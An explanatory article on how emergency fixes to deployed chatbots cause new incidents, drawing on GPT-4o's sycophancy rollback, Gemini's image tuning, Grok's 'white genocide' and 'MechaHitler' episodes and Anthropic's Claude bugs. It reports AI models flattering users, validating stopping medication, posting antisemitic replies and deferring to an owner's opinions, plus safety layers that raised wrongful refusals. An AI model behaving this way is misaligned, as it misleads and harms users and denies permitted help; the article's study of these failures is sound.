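# Emergency chatbot patches that cause new incidents, and how to test them before release

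## What an emergency patch changes and how it can cause harm

An emergency patch is a change that a developer makes to a deployed chatbot within hours or days to stop behaviour already causing harm or embarrassment. Typical patches are a new sentence in the chatbot's instructions, a new filter on its replies, or a return to an older version of the software. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, have all had public failures that their developers then tried to correct. In some cases, the correction or an earlier preventive measure itself caused a failure.

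A patch-caused incident is a new failure that would not have happened without the fix. The term does not cover a fix that fails to stop the old failure. Doctors call harm iatrogenic when the treatment causes it rather than the disease, as when an antibiotic cures a chest infection but gives the patient a dangerous gut infection. A doctor who sees a new symptom therefore has to ask whether the illness or the medicine caused it. Mistaking a side effect for the illness may lead the doctor to prescribe more of the same medicine.

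### One message through the layers of a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to describe and draw the crew of a whaling ship in 1840. Several pieces of software run between the request and the reply, and a developer can intervene at each.

In some products, especially image generators, the first is prompt rewriting, in which software alters the request before it reaches the model that answers it or draws the image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an image generator inside ChatGPT for which a language model expanded short requests into detailed ones and removed the names of public figures. After an early trial in which the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, OpenAI also tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. The whaling request could therefore reach the model with ethnicities the user never mentioned.

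A developer can change how image prompts are rewritten, without any training, by editing the instructions given to the language model that rewrites them. OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with only that kind of tuning. Adding a second rewriting step scored higher in its own tests (77.1 against 64.0, meaningful only relative to each other), but OpenAI also had to weigh delay and complexity. An edit to the instructions affects every image request in the product. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, customers of its cloud service could not switch the rewriting off, though they could read the result. "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" came back as a paragraph with a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. Rewriting can also make results worse when nothing goes visibly wrong. In a Berkeley experiment with 1,891 participants, covered in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt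 rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, it removed nearly 58 percent of DALL·E 3's advantage over its predecessor.

Developers can also patch the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Because it is plain text, a developer can replace it in an evening. After an April 2025 update made the GPT-4o model flatter ChatGPT's users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A new system prompt applies to every conversation in that product, including harmless ones, but not necessarily to other products built on the same model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes that affected the programming assistant Claude Code and two related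 products, but not customers who used the models through the API, the interface for other companies' software.

A system prompt also controls a model only loosely. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR, "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts" (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The model predicts the next word, and a sentence added to the prompt shifts those predictions, sometimes in replies unrelated to the sentence's subject.

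The chatbot may then fetch outside material, either search results or earlier posts in a thread it has joined. A developer can block a source or limit how much text comes in. This is usually a quick settings change, and it affects only conversations that use such material. But the developer doesn't control what is on the web. After Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025, users asked a newer version of Grok for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Grok searched the internet and picked up the meme about those posts. The fault arose only when Grok searched, but xAI fixed it by changing the system prompt, which also applied to conversations without any search.

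The model is the slowest part to change. OpenAI trains an update on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely. It then runs automated tests, has experienced staff try the update, and tests it on a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Retraining is therefore too slow for an emergency, but a developer can quickly return to a saved version (a rollback), which affects everyone who was using the newer one.

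A chatbot also relies on code around the model that picks words from the model's predictions and spreads requests over many machines. A fix to this code can reach different customers on different days. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fix to request routing that was released on September 4. Anthropic finished rolling it out on its own platform and Google's cloud by September 16, and on Amazon's by September 18.

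The output filter comes last. It inspects the finished reply or picture and can withhold it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a current arrangement in which a language model checks the request before any drawing starts, and a second model checks all text and images going into the generator and then the finished picture. Adding a word to a blocklist takes minutes, while retraining a filter model takes much longer. Which products a filter affects depends on where the developer has put it. In 2024, testers for Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that ChatGPT broke off any reply that contained certain people's names, while the API had no such block. Because this filter acted after the model had started to answer, users saw only an error message and could not tell what they had done wrong.

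### Four ways a fix does harm

**The fix affects requests it was not meant for.** The developer writes an instruction to prevent one bad reply, but it applies to all replies.

In an invented example, a travel company's chatbot recommends a beach that is closed because of sharks, so the company adds the line "Always mention current safety warnings" to its instructions. The chatbot then follows that line even when a user asks for a limerick about Paris, and writes one about pickpockets.

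Google's tuning to make Gemini show a range of people caused this kind of harm in February 2024, when Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) writes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". OpenAI had a milder version of the problem some months earlier, when DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human attributes to non-human things.

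**The fix makes the chatbot refuse too much.** Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request or burying the answer in warnings.

> In an invented example, a bank's chatbot explains how to forge a signature, so the bank blocks every message containing the word "forge". A blacksmith who asks for a loan to buy a new forge then gets no answer.

The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports how an extra layer of refusals affected OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With filters on requests and pictures alone, the system produced forbidden output in 4.5 percent of cases and wrongly refused in 5.9 percent. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden output fell to 2.9 percent, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 percent. Ordinary users would see different rates because the test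 used only attempts to break the system, but a developer who measured only forbidden output would have counted the extra layer as a plain improvement.

**The fix interacts with other instructions.** The combination may cause harm even if each line is harmless by itself, and testing only the new line will not reveal the problem.

In this invented example, a school's homework chatbot has the instruction "Show every step". After complaints about long answers, the school adds "Use at most three sentences." The chatbot now skips steps in long division and often gets the wrong result.

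Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 and wrote that the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Training changes can also cause harm in combination. When OpenAI first assessed why GPT-4o had become too flattering, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

Removing an emergency patch can expose a second, older fault that nobody knew about because the patch was hiding it.

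In an invented example, a shop's chatbot quotes foreign prices in the wrong currency, so the shop deletes all prices from replies about orders from abroad. A year later, the shop fixes the currency error and lifts the block. Customers then see incorrect delivery charges, which the block had hidden.

Anthropic's postmortem describes a real case. Claude writes a reply by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that on one type of chip, the system sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, was set to zero. The company added a workaround. The cause turned out to be mismatched precision, because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable.

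In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed new code that corrected the mismatch, and it removed the workaround, which now seemed to have no purpose. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a different operation, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. In certain configurations this shortcut returned completely wrong results. The fault was also inconsistent. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and results could change with unrelated conditions such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic rolled the new code back, model by model, from September 4 and replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation. It was reasonable to remove the workaround in August, because the engineers had found the cause of the bug it was written for, but they had no test for what else it was doing.

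### Three grades of evidence

By definition, whether a patch caused an incident depends on what would have happened without the patch, which nobody can observe directly. The available evidence comes in three grades.

The weakest is *sequence in time only*, where the failure came after the change. Developers change many things in the same week, so sequence can point to several possible causes or to the wrong one. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that antisemitic posts followed. In a later explanation, which Willison quotes, xAI named three other lines as the cause, although the timing had suggested this one. A code update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored those three lines, and they stayed live for 16 hours,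 according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

The developer's own statement is stronger evidence. A developer has records of what changed and when that outsiders lack, but it also has a reputation to protect, and its first explanation may change. An OpenAI employee, quoted by Willison on April 29, 2025, attributed GPT-4o's flattery to the system prompt at launch. Three days later, OpenAI published a long account that pointed to training instead. xAI blamed unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt for incidents in both February and May 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). That explanation blames a person who broke the rules, though xAI conceded that the May change had got past its review process, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*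 (2025).

The best evidence that a change caused a behaviour is a test in which removing the change, and nothing else, removes the behaviour. Removing one component at a time, such as a single line of a system prompt, is called ablation. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's prompt, found a drop of 3 percent on one evaluation, and withdrew the length limit. xAI also reported ablations for its three lines, but its quoted statement includes no results, so outsiders have only the developer's claim. A rollback is a rough version of the same test. It can show that an update as a whole caused the behaviour, but not which part of the update was responsible.

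### The main cases

None of the seven cases in the table is strictly an emergency patch. Google tuned Gemini for diversity before launch to prevent a problem. xAI said Grok's May 2025 change was unauthorized, which would mean it was not a fix, and Grok's July change was a code update that restored old instructions. The GPT-4o update was routine, Claude's new word-selection code was an ordinary repair, and Anthropic added Claude Code's length limit to prepare for a wordy new model. ChatGPT's name filter comes closest because it seems to have started as a response to an Australian mayor who threatened to sue over false statements, but he had given OpenAI 28 days to act.

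The cases are still relevant to emergency patches because a hurried change goes into the same layers and can fail in the same ways. It also gets less testing than the length limit, which Anthropic tested internally for several weeks before release without seeing any regressions.

The details in the May 2025 row come from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), whose examples include a question about a baseball player's statistics.

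| Date | Change | Purpose | New failure | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | ChatGPT: block on certain names | Probably to stop false claims about real people | Replies break off for anyone with the same name | Sequence only for the origin; for "David Mayer", lifting the block ended the failure |
| February 2024 | Gemini: tuning to show a range of people | Avoid pictures of one ethnicity only | Historically wrong images | Developer's statement |
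| April 2025 | GPT-4o: model update with several training changes | Better use of feedback, memory and fresh data | Flattery and agreement with users | Developer's statement; rollback for the update as a whole |
| May 2025 | Grok: instruction to give a set response on a political topic | None that xAI endorsed | "White genocide" in replies to unrelated questions | Developer's statement |
| July 2025 | Grok: return of old instructions through a code update | The lines asked for blunt, engaging replies | Antisemitic posts | Developer's statement, which mentions ablations |
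| August 2025 | Claude: new word-selection code, old workaround removed | Correct a mismatch of precision | Wrong choice of words in some replies | Test, for one model (Haiku 3.5) |
| April 2026 | Claude Code: length limits in the system prompt | Shorter replies | Worse programming | Test |

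## Choosing between switching off, rolling back and patching

A developer whose chatbot misbehaves in public has three remedies. It can switch the chatbot off, in whole or in part. It can roll back to the version that ran before the trouble started. Or it can keep the current version running and patch it with an added instruction or filter.

Switching off a chatbot is certain to stop its bad replies, but it also stops the good ones. Less is lost when the fault is in one feature and the developer can disable only that feature. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and left the rest running, and in July 2025 xAI suspended Grok's written replies on X. A shutdown doesn't fix the fault, so the developer still needs a rollback or a patch before it can restore the service.

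If a recent change caused the failure and the developer has kept a working copy of the old version, the effect of a rollback is easier to predict than that of a patch, because the developer has already seen the old version in public use. Users lose the new version's improvements, however. A patch keeps them and usually arrives sooner, but nobody has yet seen how the patched chatbot behaves.

| | Switching off | Rolling back | Patching |
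|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually minutes | Hours to days | Minutes to hours for a prompt or filter |
| Certainty of effect | Complete for the part that is off | High if a recent change caused the fault | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Reach | Everyone who uses that part | Everyone on the new version | Every conversation that passes through the changed layer |
| Reversibility | Easy, but the fault comes back with the service | Good, if the developer keeps both versions | Easy for a line of text |
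| Cost to users | No service | Loss of recent improvements | Risk of a new fault |

Engineers under pressure tend to choose a quick remedy. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified how Microsoft's engineers ended high-severity incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. They used improvised workarounds, such as blocking one abusive customer, in 22.4 percent of incidents, rollbacks in 15.2 percent and changes to settings in 13.0 percent. Faulty code had caused 21.5 percent of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent by repairing code, because writing a repair and taking it through the normal release process took too long. Most of the incidents were slow or failed services, and only 14.5 percent involved bad output, so the figures are better evidence of engineers' habits than of what works when a chatbot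 insults people.

### The GPT-4o episode of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and finished withdrawing it about four days later. It also published an unusually detailed account of how the fault got past its tests.

The April update combined several changes to training. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately, merges them into one model and then evaluates that model. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users may also give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them.

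OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It called all this an early assessment and did not report an ablation. According to Interconnects, the release changed both the model and the system prompt, so the model's training was not the only source of the fault.

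The finished model then went through several kinds of tests. Offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they had little chance of catching a model that praised an ordinary user's bad business plan.

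In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. These all measure whether people like the model, and flattery can improve every one of them. A good result was therefore no evidence against sycophancy, especially because OpenAI had partly trained the model on the same thumbs ratings.

The update did well in automated evaluations and A/B tests, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI calls this informal testing a vibe check. Its managers had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold the update back, and they released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

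Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, which appeared in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), is less favourable to OpenAI. According to four employees cited in the Khaleej Times printing of the article, users of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management put engagement first. If that is right, OpenAI overruled a correct warning before launch, and a dedicated sycophancy test would have helped mainly by giving the testers a number to set against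 the A/B results.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the older model before paying users, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. All users therefore had the update for about two days before OpenAI made any correction, which was longer than the rollback took.

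A rollback undoes the latest change, but it also brings back any fault the older version had. OpenAI went back to the March version of ChatGPT, which The Decoder describes as also having trouble with sycophancy. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had already received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Soon after the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed" and what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

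OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would build sycophancy evaluations into its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. For some updates, volunteers would try the model in an "alpha" phase before launch. OpenAI also promised to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations, since it had not announced this one in advance. These measures should reduce the number of emergencies, but none of them expressly covers testing an emergency change to the system prompt.

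### What the interim prompt did

The wording of that Sunday-night change is public because someone extracted the old and new prompts from ChatGPT, and Willison compared them. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The new one told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The OpenAI employee who had blamed the launch prompt described the new one as an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe hadn't caused the fault. If the patch worked, it counteracted a tendency that came from training without removing it.

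The new prompt's effect is much less certain than its wording. OpenAI wrote that the change was meant "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but it published no figures for flattery before and after, and didn't say whether the new prompt made other replies worse. Because the rollback began the next day, we can't use later impressions of the chatbot to separate the effects of the two remedies. In CNN (2025), for instance, a reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports that any human is literally a deity. But she asked only once, after the rollback.

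Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a question-and-answer session covered by VentureBeat (2025) that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to produce nuanced behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. She also said that earlier efforts to reduce hallucinations had overcorrected, producing models that hedged compulsively.

Experiments on other models suggest that an instruction can suppress flattery but cause other harm. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran eight recent models through 500 invented scenarios in which a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. An automated judge scored each conversation for sycophancy and for whether the model responded properly to the user's feelings. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model. The sycophancy failure rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra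 and from 64.4 to 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent for Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 percent for Gemini.

A third prompt, which also asked for proportionate warmth, avoided most of the damage. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it on four models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, while failures on the emotional side stayed at or below their original level. However, they had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. OpenAI's interim wording also asks for both warmth and honesty.

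An instruction can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In *THESIS-MoE* (2026), telling three open models to answer objectively made them more responsive to the user's opinion, by 29 percent for OLMoE, 8 percent for Qwen and 24 percent for Granite. All eight models in *FIGS* improved, so this result may be specific to those three models or to the wording of the instruction. The interim prompt probably reduced GPT-4o's flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much or what side effects it had.

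### The harm of waiting

OpenAI still had good reasons not to wait for better evidence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the model fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, OpenAI said. Users reported that it reassured them even when they said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. VentureBeat found that when one user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised that user's clarity and self-trust. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

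Some of those users were testing the model and weren't in danger themselves. But a service of that size will also reach people who mean what they type, and a rollback that finishes on Tuesday doesn't help someone who stops taking medication on Sunday evening. Leaving the chatbot alone for another day also harms people, even if they are harder to count than those harmed by a bad patch. The developer knows that the present fault is doing harm, whereas the patch only might cause a new one, and the developer can undo a bad patch by deleting a line of text.

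The old fault continues while a developer runs tests, so a test that takes a day has to prevent a great deal of harm to be worth running. Switching ChatGPT off would have ended the flattery at once, but it would also have removed the service from people who were using it for schoolwork, programming or support on a hard evening. Most of them had no complaint. Jang said some even liked the new personality, particularly for brainstorming.

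This argument for speed is strong, but it holds only if the patch is more likely to help than to harm. A new fault can also lead someone to do something irreversible before the developer deletes the line. So it matters how often hurried fixes go wrong.

### How often software fixes are faulty

Faulty fixes have been counted for ordinary software, but there is no comparable count for chatbot patches. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied repairs to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a large commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, 39 percent of fixes were incorrect. Unfamiliarity with the code contributed, as 27 percent of the incorrect fixes came from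 developers who had never worked on those files.

Firefox's "patch uplift" is a closer equivalent of the emergency patch. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, normally moved new code through two test channels for six weeks each before general release, but could let an urgent patch skip one or more of these stages. Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017), in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, examined 7,267 uplift requests from September 2014 to August 2016. They identified faulty patches by tracing each later bug fix back to the changes that had last modified the same lines of code. About 8 percent of the uplifted patches had caused a regression, meaning they broke something that used to work. Larger patches were more likely to be faulty.

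Eight percent is lower than the rate for Firefox changes in general. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 11,910 changes, or 12.2 percent of those studied, introduced new bugs, a conservative count because some bugs go undetected. The lower rate doesn't show that hurrying is safe, because the two studies used different methods and the larger one included new features and code reorganisations as well as fixes. Mozilla's release managers also rejected risky requests, which tended to be the complex ones. Only 285 of the 7,267 requests were for promotion straight to the public version, where Mozilla's rules were strictest.

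One faulty fix can also lead to another. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examined cases in which repairing one regression introduced the next. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) reports that bugs in such chains took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones and involved 1.3 times as many developers, based on a sample of 1,579 regression bugs from 57 Linux versions. It also cites a study of 5,741 Linux bug reports in which about half of the bugs were regressions. That figure is a share of bugs, not of changes, so it doesn't mean that half of all fixes are faulty.

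The software studies show that faulty fixes are common even among careful engineers, but their rates apply only loosely to chatbots. Ordinary code usually gives the same result when a test is repeated, while a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. A code fix mostly affects the parts of the program that use it, but a line in the system prompt is included in every conversation. Users also report crashes more readily than a slightly colder tone, so a count of known faults would miss many of a prompt's side effects. On the other hand, a developer can remove a sentence from a prompt much faster than an operating system company can update its customers' machines.

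### A break-even calculation

A developer can still ask how high that probability would have to be before patching became a mistake. In an invented example, a chatbot sends 1 million replies an hour, and 1 in 2,000 is bad, which makes 500 bad replies an hour. A rollback takes 24 hours and has its full effect only at the end. If the developer does nothing else, users receive

24 × 500 = 12,000 bad replies.

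Alternatively, the developer starts the rollback and also releases a patch after one hour. The patch cuts the rate of bad replies by 80 percent, to 100 an hour, for the remaining 23 hours:

500 + 23 × 100 = 2,800 bad replies.

But with probability *p* the patch causes a new fault in 1 reply in 500, or 2,000 an hour, and the developer needs 16 hours to notice and correct it. That adds 32,000 bad replies. On average, patching first is better only if

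2,800 + 32,000*p* < 12,000, so *p* < 9,200 / 32,000, or about 29 percent.

So the patch can be a good bet even if it has a one-in-five chance of causing a fault nearly three times as large as the whole original problem. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table below changes one thing about the original example.

| Change to the example | Patching first is better if *p* is below |
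|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| The patch cuts bad replies by 40 percent instead of 80 | 14% |
| The rollback moves users to the old version steadily over the 24 hours | 14% |
| The rollback takes 4 hours | 4% |
| The developer withdraws a faulty patch after 16 hours, and the old fault returns | 26% |
| The developer withdraws a faulty patch after 2 hours, and the old fault returns | 74% |

If a rollback is quick, a patch can prevent little further harm, so even a small risk from the patch isn't worth taking. If the rollback is slow, the best way to make patching safer is to notice a bad patch early, but developers can't count on doing so. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of generative AI incidents at Microsoft, compared with 13.7 percent for other cloud services.

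At any of the software rates, from 8 to 24 percent, patching would be the better choice in the original example. Where the threshold is 14 percent, the choice would depend on which rate applied, and where the rollback takes four hours, patching would be the wrong choice at all of them. These rates cover more than *p* does, though, because *p* refers only to a fault that spoils 1 reply in 500 for most of a day, and many software regressions are much smaller.

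The calculation also treats all bad replies as equally harmful. If the old fault makes the chatbot encourage people to stop taking their medication and the new one only makes it curt, the developer might count a new bad reply as a tenth of an old one. The new fault then does as much harm as 3,200 old bad replies, so patching first is better even if the new fault is certain. If the new replies are ten times as harmful as the old ones, the threshold falls to about 3 percent.

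Switching the chatbot off for the same 24 hours would prevent all 12,000 bad replies but withhold 24 million replies in total, so users would lose 1,999 good replies for every bad one prevented. That may be justified when a bad reply could get someone killed, but it is a lot to lose to avoid excessive praise.

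## Finding the cause before writing the fix

A developer can roll back an update without knowing which part of it caused the problem. To write a patch, the developer needs to know which line to delete or what a new line should counteract. A wrong guess leaves the original fault in place and adds an unnecessary instruction.

Grok is the best-documented example of how hard it can be to find the cause of a chatbot failure. xAI changed Grok's instructions many times in 2025, sometimes after a failure and sometimes shortly before one, and Grok's replies on X are public.

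### Grok's instructions from February to July 2025

In February 2025, users shared screenshots in which Grok said that Elon Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. About two days later, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had been naming the two men when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X.

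Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. But according to The Decoder, Grok's answers to the same questions were still softened after the removal. Something else must have been softening them by then, perhaps another instruction or news articles about the affair that Grok found in its searches.

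On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X. The change told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. For several hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary, the renaming of HBO Max or cuts to Medicaid. xAI didn't say who had made the change. It promised stricter review of prompt changes and began publishing the prompts.

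Before xAI explained the fault, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned that a subtler change to the model itself would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Because Grok was ignoring the questions, he thought xAI was putting text about South Africa in front of every request. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt, but he named two other possibilities. xAI might have trained the model on new examples that it then applied too widely, or it might have amplified a concept inside the model, as Anthropic once did on purpose to make a version of Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. xAI's statement supported the system prompt explanation. The breadth and speed of a fault can therefore suggest which layer of the system caused it before anyone has run a test.

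The July failure followed complaints about Grok's politics. In June, an X user objected when Grok wrote that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On another occasion, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. WUSF (2025) reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that Grok then named low fertility rates instead.

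On June 21, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies that Czopek collected included claims that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths and that Michelle Obama is a man. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

xAI then added two lines to Grok's published prompt. One told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The other was the line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, which applied only "as long as they are well substantiated". Czopek dates the change to the holiday weekend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, gives Monday, July 7, on the word of Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI.

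xAI released the code update it blames at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7. The next day, an account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, insulted children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok commented on the surname, used a catchphrase that antisemites attach to Jewish names, and recommended Hitler to deal with such people. xAI noticed the posts that morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update.

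A day later, xAI released Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the new model found the "MechaHitler" meme, and it sometimes based its opinions on Musk's. AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, reported that Grok searched Musk's posts before giving a one-word answer on Israel and Palestine, although it didn't cite him on most questions. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so it could agree with the company.

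xAI corrected both faults through the prompt. One new line required answers to "stem from your independent analysis". Another told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and xAI later extended it with the words "even when asked".

### How three lines worked on a hostile thread

The July 7 update brought back eleven old instructions, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* lists in its copy of xAI's full statement. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI wrote that its ablations had identified three lines as the culprits:

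- The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and told Grok not to repeat information from the original post.

All three are reasonable in an ordinary thread. If someone jokes about their football team and asks Grok for a comment, Grok gives a cheeky answer instead of explaining the game.

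Suppose several people are sneering at a woman's Jewish surname and one of them tags Grok. The model receives the thread along with the instructions. Because the thread is contemptuous, the instruction to reflect its tone makes a contemptuous reply more likely. The line about offending people removes a reason to hold back. The line about being engaging works against a refusal, because refusals are dull, and may also lead Grok to go further than the other posts, since it isn't supposed to repeat them.

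xAI's explanation is similar. It said the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech. Musk's remark on July 9, quoted by Engadget, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" fits this too. There may also have been a feedback loop. Once Grok has posted a hostile reply, that reply is part of the thread, and the next one has a worse tone to reflect.

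### Did the old lines or the published ones do it?

xAI says the restored instructions caused the posts and that the underlying model was not involved. The worst posts did come after the update. There is also some outside support for the claim about the model. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, noted that by all reports only the public Grok on X had gone wrong, while the private version in its own tab behaved normally. If xAI had damaged a model that both versions shared, both should have misbehaved.

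But Grok had posted antisemitic replies before the update. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the weekend before in which a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into films. Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. NBC News found that Grok had earlier criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. A code change made late on Monday can't have caused a reply posted on Saturday or Sunday. These replies were much milder than praise for Hitler, but they suggest Grok had started to change before the old instructions returned.

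The two published lines are the most obvious possible causes, and Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* concluded that they likely contributed, but there are others. One user quoted by thezvi complained of partisan answers before the published prompt changed. Another pointed to a larger edit two days earlier, which had removed warnings about X posts and search results. thezvi didn't believe that a line permitting politically incorrect claims could produce such posts by itself, and presumed that xAI had also retrained the model.

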